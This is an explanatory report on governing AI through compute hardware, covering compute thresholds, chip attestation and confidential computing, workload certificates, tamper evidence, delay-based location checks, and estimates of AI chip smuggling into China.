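# Verifiable AI hardware, public access to compute, and their effect on AI risk

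## AI compute and why it can be governed

Developers of advanced AI need large numbers of specialised chips to train their models, and more to run them for users. Compute is the processing power used for both. No developer can build a leading model without enough of it, however good its data and staff, so whoever controls the chips has some control over who develops AI. The three main ways to use that control are to build chips that can prove what they are, where they are and what they have computed; to give more people access to compute; and to let states decide who receives chips.

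### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialised for AI workloads. The most common type is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), which developed from image-rendering chips that researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010. The examples below use the H100, a data-centre GPU from the US company Nvidia. No single chip is fast enough to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them over a fast network to form a cluster that can work on one job.

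A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a cluster of chips passes very large amounts of text or other data through the model and corrects the parameters a little each time. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy of a model, but serving many users takes thousands. Google estimated that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

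Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that all chips perform over a whole training run. This total is easy to confuse with speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. At 312 trillion FLOP per second, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

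For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words into which developers split their text. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It performs about two on the way forward through the model (one multiplication and one addition) and about four on the way back, when it works out how to correct the parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with one trillion parameters would reach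 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

A developer can also start from the hardware, and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. The Commission puts the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and at about 40 per cent utilisation an H100 delivers roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

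10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

Completing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. With a tenth as many, it would take 1,000 days, and competitors would have overtaken it long before it finished.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

A cluster of 29,000 chips is hard to hide. According to Sastry and colleagues, a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking, comparable to the demand of tens of thousands of US households. The operator also needs a large building, a grid connection and permits. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute at this scale a better point of control than the other inputs to AI, and detectability is one of them.

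Compute is also excludable. The owner of a chip can refuse to let others use it, and processing power that one job is using is unavailable to other jobs. Data and algorithms lack this property once published, because anyone can then copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody has a comparably good measure of a laboratory's talent.

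Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the data-centre GPU design market, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. A rule that binds these three companies can cover most advanced AI chips before they leave the factory.

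The grades below for the ingredients of AI and the resulting trained model are the authors' own judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

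Controls on compute are most likely to work before and during training, because a trained model is hard to detect. The model is a file that thieves may steal or that its developer may release as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. After that, using it takes only modest hardware, and a regulator has little chance of finding every copy.

Even then they are far from foolproof. An operator may put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images can't show whether the machines in a data centre train AI models or do other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which considers how rival states could check on each other, favours tracking chips along the supply chain over searching for secret buildings, partly because better methods of training across many sites will let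 scattered data centres work as one. The concentration of manufacturing may not last either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is already getting shorter.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Governments can put these properties to work in three ways, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

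Visibility is knowledge of who develops advanced AI and on what scale. Public information about chips and data centres gives a rough picture, and governments can learn more by requiring developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. Cloud companies are a useful source because most developers rent chips from them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together run most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and such companies already record chip-hours for billing. An international registry of AI chips could extend this knowledge across borders.

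Allocation is the power to change who gets compute and for what purpose. A government might subsidise computing time for universities or for work on defences against cyberattacks. It might also help countries with little computing capacity, or limit the supply of compute to slow AI progress overall. Export controls, which restrict the chips that can be sent abroad, are another form of allocation.

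Compute can be used to enforce rules. In the simplest case, a cloud company cuts off a customer who has broken the law. More ambitious proposals would build the rules into the hardware, for example by limiting how many chips an owner can link together, or by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run starts.

Sastry and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and say they disagree widely about which would be desirable. Allocation and enforcement both depend on visibility, since a regulator can hardly stop a training run it doesn't know about.

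### Compute thresholds

The tool lawmakers have used most so far is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster in the example above would pass in ten days. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before training begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

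A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, but cannot avoid the classification by citing safety measures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

A model's official compute figure depends on what the guidelines count. They include the compute a developer uses to generate its own private training data, even for samples it discards. They exclude safety testing and failed experiments. They also exclude the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, where developers train a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's behaviour. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability but a far lower official figure.

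The developer does this calculation itself, by any method it chooses, provided that the result is accurate to within 30 per cent in its own "best judgement" and it documents its assumptions. Ansari finds the same reliance on self-reported figures in the EU, the UK and the US, where a 2023 executive order required reports on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. None of the three has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run. If a company reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the regulator therefore has to rely largely on its word. The AI Act lets the Commission enforce the EU's duties with fines from August 2026, but fines deter false reporting only if someone can detect it.

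Even an accurate compute figure may be a poor guide to risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She attributes much of the progress to better data and training techniques. A model can also become more capable after training if its operator lets it use more compute on each answer, and a count of training FLOP misses that gain. Researchers have a weak record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Hooker would prefer a threshold that is adjusted each year based on the models released, and an index that combines several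 measures of risk.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by parameter count, while the law uses FLOP. Training a small model can take a lot of compute if the developer uses enough text. In the Commission's list of examples, a model with 1.7 billion parameters took about five times as much training compute as one with 3.8 billion. Her points about training techniques and compute used after training do not depend on parameter counts.

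Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and a cruder one for its risks. They defend its use because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas capabilities cannot be tested until a model exists and the number of users is unknown until release. A developer that trains with less compute to evade a threshold will also usually end up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, with the results determining which restrictions apply. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a duty to register a model has little downside, while rules on how a company may deploy it would need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

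Using a compute threshold as a filter is a convincing answer to the problem of false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter never catches. The European Commission has the power to designate such a model, but this helps only once somebody has noticed it. Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

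It is also unclear whether compute thresholds should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler see more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower them, but cheaper compute will also let smaller companies cross them, which is a reason to raise them. They estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would take the largest runs from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about twenty months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. A badly set threshold does limited damage if crossing it only triggers a notification, but it would do more if chips were designed to halt at a fixed count of FLOP, as some proposals envisage.

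### Three arrangements and four kinds of risk

Verifiable hardware would provide evidence in place of the developer's word. The prover, the party making a claim about its chips, would supply proof of the chips' identity, location or past computations, and the verifier would check it. Scher and Thiergart think such checks are necessary for any international agreement on AI, because some states may see an advantage in breaking it.

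Broad access is meant to let more people work with advanced AI. Governments can provide public compute, computing power that they fund and offer free or below the market price to researchers, firms or public bodies. Owners of scattered machines can also pool them over the internet to train a model.

Under state allocation, governments decide which people, firms or countries receive chips or computing time. A government may pursue all three arrangements at once, for instance by licensing chip exports while paying for a national research cluster.

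Verifiable hardware and public access to compute affect different AI risks differently. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons as examples. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Concentration of power means that a few companies, governments or individuals gain so much control over advanced AI that others can no longer hold them in check. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on compute could cause this. Racing between developers is competition in which companies or states cut back on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead.

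## How a chip proves its identity and its software

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it has loaded. A verifier can check the statement without visiting the data centre. Cloud customers already use attestation before they send confidential data to a rented machine. Attestation is harder in AI regulation because the party being checked has physical control of the chips and may be a company or state that wants to hide a training run.

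### Remote attestation step by step

Attestation relies on digital signatures and hashes. A chip signs a message with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible.

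On Nvidia's H100 the process runs roughly as follows, according to Ansari and to a user's account on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip. This key is the root of trust, on which every later step depends.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
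3. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that operates the hardware, has a valid signature. This check is called secure boot. The chip also records hashes of the software it loads, known as measurements.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
5. The chip returns a signed report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
6. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurements with known good values.

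Each element prevents a particular kind of cheating. An operator cannot pass off software as a chip, because the software would have no key certified by Nvidia. If somebody has altered a genuine chip's firmware, the measurements will not match the known good values. The nonce prevents the operator from saving a clean report, changing the software and then resending the old report. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes a similar test for the certificates behind the known good values, which prevents anyone from using an out-of-date reply to hide that a certificate has been revoked.

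The known good values also come from Nvidia. According to Intel, Nvidia's attestation service compares each report with "golden measurements" from an Nvidia database. *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a page on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki, shows entries for individual releases of GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one hash on the BlueField-3, an Nvidia network processor, covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware that can change, and another covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

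A model's owner can encrypt the model and have a key server release the decryption key only to a machine that passes the check. Nvidia's *Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the hash of the approved software image before the server releases any key for production use.

### Confidential computing on current chips

Confidential computing stops the owner of a machine from reading a customer's data, which attestation alone does not do. It runs the job in an area of the hardware that the owner cannot read or alter. In Alibaba Cloud's description of a server with a central processor (CPU) and a GPU, software in the protected part of the CPU first sets up encryption keys with the GPU. After that, only encrypted data travels between the two chips, and a firewall keeps other GPUs from reading the GPU's memory directly. The customer can ask for attestation reports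 before sending any data. In Intel's version, two independent services check these reports, one run by Intel and the other by Nvidia.

Nvidia offers confidential computing and attestation on its Hopper (including the H100), Blackwell and Rubin generations of data-centre GPU, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*. Ansari objects that the protection covers only one GPU at a time, which would make it useless for attesting a large training run.

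Nvidia's account of its newest generation, Vera Rubin, suggests that this objection is out of date. The main product is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia lists the chips as in full production. Nvidia says that a single protected area spans the whole rack and that the links between GPUs are encrypted. The previous CPU, Grace, did not support confidential computing. Attestation now covers CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and the running workload, and works even in a data centre with no internet connection. These are the manufacturer's own claims, including the claim that encryption hardly slows the machine down. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would fill about 400 such racks, so a verifier would still need to establish how the racks work together.

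### Workload certificates

An ordinary attestation report identifies the software on a chip but does not record what that software later produced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this record through workload certificates, which would state that a given model came from given code and data, or that a given model produced a given output.

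When developers load a job onto a cluster, they would declare whether it is training or inference and where in memory the parameters and data will be. System software already identified by attestation would compare the declaration with the code and the chips' activity. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly exchange and combine information about the parameters, which creates a recognisable pattern of traffic. The chips would then sign the certificate.

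The certificate does not have to reveal trade secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a developer can hand over the hash of a file and keep the file private. If the developer later has to show the file to an inspector, the hash proves that it is the same file.

Confidential computing would also let a regulator test the model without receiving a copy. Both sides could read the test program in advance. The hardware would run it on the model named in the certificate and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

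A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. The full version has to work even when a developer tries to cheat, for example by disguising a model's real parameters as harmless data. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A developer might also connect attested chips to others that keep no records. To prevent this, each chip could require proof that the other chips in its cluster follow the same rules.

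A developer could also withhold an inconvenient certificate. Chips could count the certificates they issue, in storage where the number can only go up, so that the verifier would notice a missing one. If the certificates also recorded how many chip-hours each job took, a regulator could compare them with the training compute a company reports.

### What attestation does not prove

An attestation report covers only the chips that take part in attestation. A developer could truthfully attest 10,000 chips and train its most dangerous model on another 10,000 in a different building. Finding those chips requires other methods, such as tracking deliveries from the factory, interviewing whistleblowers or gathering intelligence.

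A match with the known good values shows that a chip loaded the approved software, but that software may still contain undiscovered flaws. Baker and colleagues point out that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and that researchers found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it within a few years. They see more promise in small hypervisors, programs that isolate the jobs on a machine from one another. Some have only tens of thousands of lines, so experts can audit them far more thoroughly. Approved software may also do harm while working as intended, since the same training program can produce a useful model or a dangerous one depending on the data.

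The procedure also depends on the chip's manufacturer being honest. For the separate root-of-trust chips in some of its products, Nvidia (2025) accepts only certificates that lead back to its own root certificate. For its networking products, Nvidia vouches for the device and supplies the known good values. A bank renting a server may accept that, but the Chinese government has much less reason to trust Nvidia's word about American data centres. The US government would have the same doubts about chips from Huawei.

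A dishonest manufacturer might keep copies of the chips' keys and use them to forge reports, or sign a malicious firmware update. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties to an agreement could revoke keys they no longer trust and work out the known good values together.

Even then, the hardware might contain a backdoor. Harack and colleagues argue that even a state with extensive resources could not prove that a finished advanced chip has no backdoor. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of examining all of them destroy the chip. An inspector who has dissected one chip also cannot prove that the next one is identical.

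Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and compare them with the manufacturer's design if it were disclosed. Both groups have a point, because the value of sampling depends on how many chips a cheat has to alter. A hidden training run would need thousands of altered chips, so a modest sample would probably include one. But if a single altered chip is enough to steal data from a whole cluster, inspectors are unlikely to pick it.

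### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the attestation of current commercial hardware. Manufacturers had not promised protection against every such attack. Harack and colleagues note, for example, that Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

The longer record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. But breaking an iPhone's secure boot, which was common in the early 2010s, is now much harder. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but a flaw in the hardware usually stays for the life of the chip. Phones with weak security soon go out of use, while Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at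 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust but may prove good enough.

Some authors therefore want governments to accept tamper-evident hardware, on which tampering leaves detectable traces. This is a lower standard than tamper-proof hardware, which would prevent tampering altogether and which Harack and colleagues treat as a theoretical idea. Ansari recommends the tamper-evident standard and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a state from misusing nuclear material but have a good chance of finding out.

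The protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. A company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting duties will mostly look for weaknesses in the software. Signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot can in principle defend against such attacks, and both already exist in some form on chips such as the H100.

A well-funded criminal group in a country that tolerates it may also physically attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. Ansari wants the hardware to make such attacks more expensive than following the rules. But a group that never meant to follow the rules would instead compare the cost of an attack with the cost of getting compute some other way.

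A state has specialised laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari accepts that some of these attacks will succeed, and relies on inspections, dissection of sample chips and inconsistencies in chip registries to reveal them. Altering thousands of chips this way would be too expensive even for a state. Ansari is more worried about a backdoor that a state inserts during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would contain it.

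Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody looks for it. Under a treaty, inspectors could regularly open a random sample of sealed enclosures. Between visits, a verifier could signal each chip every few seconds and require it to respond using its secret key, which would leave little time to modify the hardware unnoticed. Harack and colleagues caution that AI chips often break down, so a missing response is not good evidence of tampering. This approach is much less useful for smuggled chips, because no inspector will visit them. Export controls would need hardware that resists attack, or a way to detect that chips have gone missing.

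### Open designs

Most outsiders have to trust that a chip is secure because they cannot see how it works. Hardware security researchers told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products before release. At the time, Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Its GPUs also had no region used only for security. Many of the experts interviewed would have preferred one, because a simpler component is easier to protect.

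An open design lets anyone examine the root of trust. Open-source examples include OpenTitan, which began as a separate security chip, and Caliptra, a block that manufacturers can build into larger data-centre chips. According to Ansari, the designers of one proposed guarantee processor (a separate chip that would supervise an AI chip) recommend using either design so that the public can audit it. In a 2025 essay on openness and verifiability, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues more broadly that people should be able to check every layer of the technology they depend on, including the hardware.

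Companies have reason to refuse because their designs are valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that more trustworthy products may partly compensate them, and that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading AI chips. The root of trust is also only a small part of a chip, so a manufacturer could publish that part's design without revealing what makes its products fast.

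Publishing a design does not prove that the manufacturer has used it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust might be a decoy, present on the chip while another circuit controls it. A verifier would have to confirm that the published component controls the chip, which brings back the problem of inspecting finished hardware. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors can reliably image simpler chips with a single layer and larger circuits. Such chips are too slow to train advanced AI, but one could be fast enough to serve as a separate security chip. Open designs are therefore most convincing when the security functions are on a separate chip that is simple enough for both sides to inspect.

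### Telling individual chips apart

A registry of AI chips needs to tell chips apart reliably. A secret key can identify a chip, but anyone who copies the key can impersonate the chip, and Harack and colleagues see serious open questions about how safe such keys are. A possible alternative is a physical unclonable function, which uses tiny random manufacturing variations that make each chip's circuits behave slightly differently. The manufacturer or an inspector sends signals to a new chip and records the responses. Later, the same signals should produce nearly the same responses from that chip and different ones from any other. To forge a chip's identity this way, someone would have to reproduce variations that the manufacturer cannot control.

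Ansari considers the technique promising for chip registries but reports that its security and feasibility need more research. The technique also does not help expose a dishonest manufacturer, because a chip with a backdoor still has a unique fingerprint.

A much cheaper method may be enough if inspectors visit in person. They could cover part of each chip with glitter in adhesive, photograph the random pattern, and check at the next visit that it still matches. A registry that updates itself over the internet would probably still need a private key in every chip, because the chip itself would have to respond to a verifier's signal.

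## Checking where a chip is

A chip that signs messages with a secret key can also help to show where it is. The US government has the most immediate use for this, because it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, enforces these controls. It has no reliable way of knowing where a chip ends up after export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

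### Measuring distance by delay

Most proposals for location verification rely on delay. The verifier sets up landmark servers, which are computers in known places. A landmark challenges the chip with a nonce, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can only come from nearby. The greatest possible distance d between the landmark and the chip is:

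d = v(RTT − t) / 2

Here RTT is the round-trip time, and t is the time the chip needs to process the challenge and sign its reply. The signal's speed, v, is about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

Suppose a chip takes 4 ms to reply to a landmark in Singapore, including 0.5 ms of processing. The signal travelled for the other 3.5 ms, so at 200 km per ms the chip is at most 200 × 3.5 ÷ 2 = 350 km away. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 20 ms because it is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is outside mainland China. But it may not be in Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 350 km.

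A cautious verifier would leave some margin, because an operator might find a way to sign replies faster or send them by radio, which travels at nearly 300,000 km per second. If the verifier assumes that speed and no processing time, the limit in the example rises to 600 km, which is still less than a third of the way to Hainan.

Another computer cannot answer for the chip because it lacks the chip's key. A machine in Singapore could forward each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, but the detour would take at least 26 ms.

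Slowing the signal does not help a smuggler either, because delay can only widen the area where the chip might be. If the operator of a chip in Singapore delayed its reply to 24 ms, the limit would grow to 2,350 km. That area includes Hainan, so the chip would no longer pass the check. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen needs a faster reply, which is physically impossible.

This protection applies only while the verifier treats each delay as a maximum distance. Many geolocation systems instead convert the delays from several landmarks into an estimated position, which an operator can shift by slowing some replies more than others. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finding a chip anywhere in the world still involves several unsolved problems. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is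 easier, and chip companies could probably offer this soon through software alone.

IAPS also warns about dark fibre, private cable without the detours and congestion of the public internet. A verifier that relies on typical internet speeds might assume that signals travel only 100 km per millisecond. It would then place the chip in the example within 175 km, although a chip connected by dark fibre could be 350 km away. Assuming the highest physically possible speed avoids this mistake, but it gives a larger area, which is harder to fit inside a permitted country.

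Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centres they check, especially near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there could confirm that a chip in the same city was not in China only if the signal's travel time stayed below about 1.4 ms. An indirect internet route can easily take longer. The choice of servers also matters. The online tutorial *AI Compute Governance* includes measurements from British Columbia in September 2024, in which Amazon's cloud replied several times faster than Microsoft's.

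A smuggler who copied the chip's key could still cheat by putting the key on a computer in Singapore and running the chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead. They report re-identifying GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. That is encouraging, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

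### Signal checks and inspections compared

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation in *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). To be effective, a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judged that only physical inspections and delay checks currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results.

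Delay checks are by far the least precise form of geolocation, as estimates from IAPS show:

| Method | Accuracy | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3 to 100 m | Easy to fake; satellite signals may not reach a chip indoors |
| Nearby networks, such as mobile masts and wifi | About 50 to 500 m in most urban areas | Relies on insecure infrastructure; usually needs an added antenna |
| Signal delay | About 10 to 1,000 km | Needs many secure landmarks |

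For export controls, a location check needs to be hard to fake more than it needs to be precise. With an error of several hundred kilometres, a verifier cannot find a building but can still tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China. GPS is precise enough to find the building, but IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200.

Internet addresses are similarly easy to manipulate. In October 2026, the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Lava cautioned that the chips might be elsewhere, because an operator can route traffic through another country. A smuggler could use the same method to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

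The CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, estimating for each scenario what the checks would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. In every scenario, delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is plausible because software can check thousands of chips for little more than it costs to check one, whereas every inspection requires somebody to travel. However, the result comes from a model, and smugglers may adapt in ways the model leaves out.

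IAPS estimated in 2024 that setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million, which is about the price of 33 H100s. This figure is the price of a system, whereas CSET's comparison concerns what each method detects for the money. Investigators would also have to follow up suspicious results, which a budget for servers and software does not cover.

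CSET concludes that combining delay checks with a small number of physical inspections would probably work best. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. They expect location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the higher costs might deter some smugglers, but nobody can know how many.

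### What location checks miss

A chip can reply only while it has power and a network connection. Before installation, it may spend weeks in a warehouse or on a ship, where a smuggler can divert it without producing a suspicious signal. The verifier would notice only that the chip had never reported from its declared destination.

IAPS suggests treating a chip as suspicious if it never reports or stops reporting. But breakdowns, maintenance and firewall changes also stop chips from reporting. If a regulator monitored a million chips and one per cent were offline on a given day, it would have to account for 10,000 chips. IAPS expects regulators to watch groups of chips, such as all those that one customer bought or one company shipped. If only one chip in a thousand isn't reporting, it is probably broken, but a visit would be justified if a whole shipment wasn't reporting.

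A change in a chip's usual delay may also be a sign that someone has moved it. For example, a chip in Malaysia that has always answered a landmark in about 5 ms may suddenly take 40 ms. The network operator may have changed the route instead, so a longer delay is only a reason to look more closely.

To interpret any of these signals, the regulator needs to know who owns each chip and where it should be. IAPS would therefore combine location checks with a central chip registry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly recommends that companies notify BIS when controlled chips are exported, re-exported or change owners. Detecting a smuggled chip does not stop it from working unless its maker has added a remote lock, which is a much more contentious idea.

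Some operators deliberately keep their data centres off the internet, or "air-gapped", so signal checks are impossible. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that supports location checks, proposes periodic on-site audits instead.

Even accurate location checks leave a larger gap, because they don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check will correctly report that the chips are in Malaysia. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of the work as three separate things to verify. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented access supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. BIS has restricted this access since 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but location data cannot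 show whether a data centre complies.

Rented access also makes other evidence of smuggling harder to interpret. In November 2026, the US researcher Will Depue reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. His method uses the starting values of a model's parameters. Software generates these values in a pattern that depends on the type of GPU, and some of that pattern can survive training. According to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, Depue reproduced 445 complete rows of starting values from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a B300, a Blackwell chip, but could not do so on an older H100. His method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. This is strong evidence that somebody used Blackwell chips, but the companies may have rented them abroad.

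### How many chips reach China

Smuggling is easy partly because chip designers often do not sell directly to users. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers another opportunity. According to Tavenner's interview, US indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. On 1 October, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

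Cases like these give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled into China, so researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, have built statistical models to estimate the total. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. For 2024 alone, Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* gives an estimate of about 140,000 chips, or about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training AI. High-end estimates would raise that share to 40 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it.

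The range is wide because the most important quantities are unknown. Epoch AI lists the amount of undetected smuggling and the share of missing chips that actually reached China among its main uncertainties. Feldgoise likewise says it matters greatly whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling remains hidden. If investigators had found 50,000 smuggled chips, the total number smuggled would be 100,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

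C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that traces illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were usually a small item in a multimillion-dollar contract with a little-known supplier. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

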